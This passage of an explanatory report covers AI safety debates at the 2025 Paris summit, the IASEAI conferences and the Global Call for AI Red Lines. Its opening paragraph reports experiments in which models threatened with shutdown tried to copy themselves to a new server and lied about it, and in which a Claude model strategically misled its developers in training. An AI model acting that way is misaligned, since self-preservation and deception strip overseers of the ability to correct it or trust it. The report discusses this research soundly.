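But Bouverot was wrong to say there was no evidence. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research placed leading models in a fictional scenario that threatened them with shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to a new server, and sometimes lied about it when the researchers asked why. The same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed that a version of the Claude model had strategically misled its developers during training. The experiments showed some of the behaviour that would make an escape more likely, but not that a model could escape in practice, since the copying attempts failed and the scenario was invented. Bouverot could more fairly have said that experts disagreed about the size of the risk.

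Bengio acknowledged the disagreement but thought the possible harm was grave enough to justify the precautionary principle of taking preventive measures before scientists reach a consensus. R Street praised Vance for rejecting that principle. Much of the argument in Paris was about whether the companies that want to release powerful models or the people who want to restrict them should have to prove their case. Tegmark's proposal for a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration would put the burden of proof on companies, while Vance would leave it with their critics.

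Russell suspected that France had downgraded safety for commercial reasons, saying the move looked like an attempt to say "we want to charge ahead". France had lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act, and it announced more than €109 billion of AI investment at the summit. But Macron disagreed with Vance about regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Industry was also divided. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS.

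### Later appeals

Speakers at the IASEAI conference in Paris kept making similar demands. Russell, listed with his IASEAI title, signed a declaration from The Elders calling on governments to manage AI for the public good. His fellow speakers Bengio, Ressa and Kate Crawford signed it too. Signing the declaration is better evidence that they support government action than speaking at the conference.

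The Global Call for AI Red Lines attracted much more attention than the IASEAI statement. About 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, had signed it by its launch in September 2025. One of the three non-profits that organised it was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Russell backed the campaign, repeating almost word for word what he had said in Paris about the last event in human history.

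The campaign made a narrower demand than the Call to Action. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do anywhere, and to enforce that agreement. Its organisers suggested prohibitions, such as AI designing biological weapons or impersonating people, but left governments to choose. The deadline makes it possible to check whether governments have complied, which is difficult with a general request for cooperation. Leaving the choice open probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it postponed the hardest negotiations. According to The Future Society, participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a policy meeting, were still exploring which risks to cover, discussing autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, AI control of critical infrastructure and large-scale manipulation, among others.

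IASEAI took up the same theme at its second Paris conference, held from 24 to 26 February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, and that most business leaders had never heard of the event. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*, the conference stressed an urgent need for international red lines. There is no known closing statement from this second conference, and no sign that the later appeals cite the first conference's ten points.

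Governments have until 31 December 2026 to meet the red lines deadline. In early December there was no sign of an enforceable international agreement.
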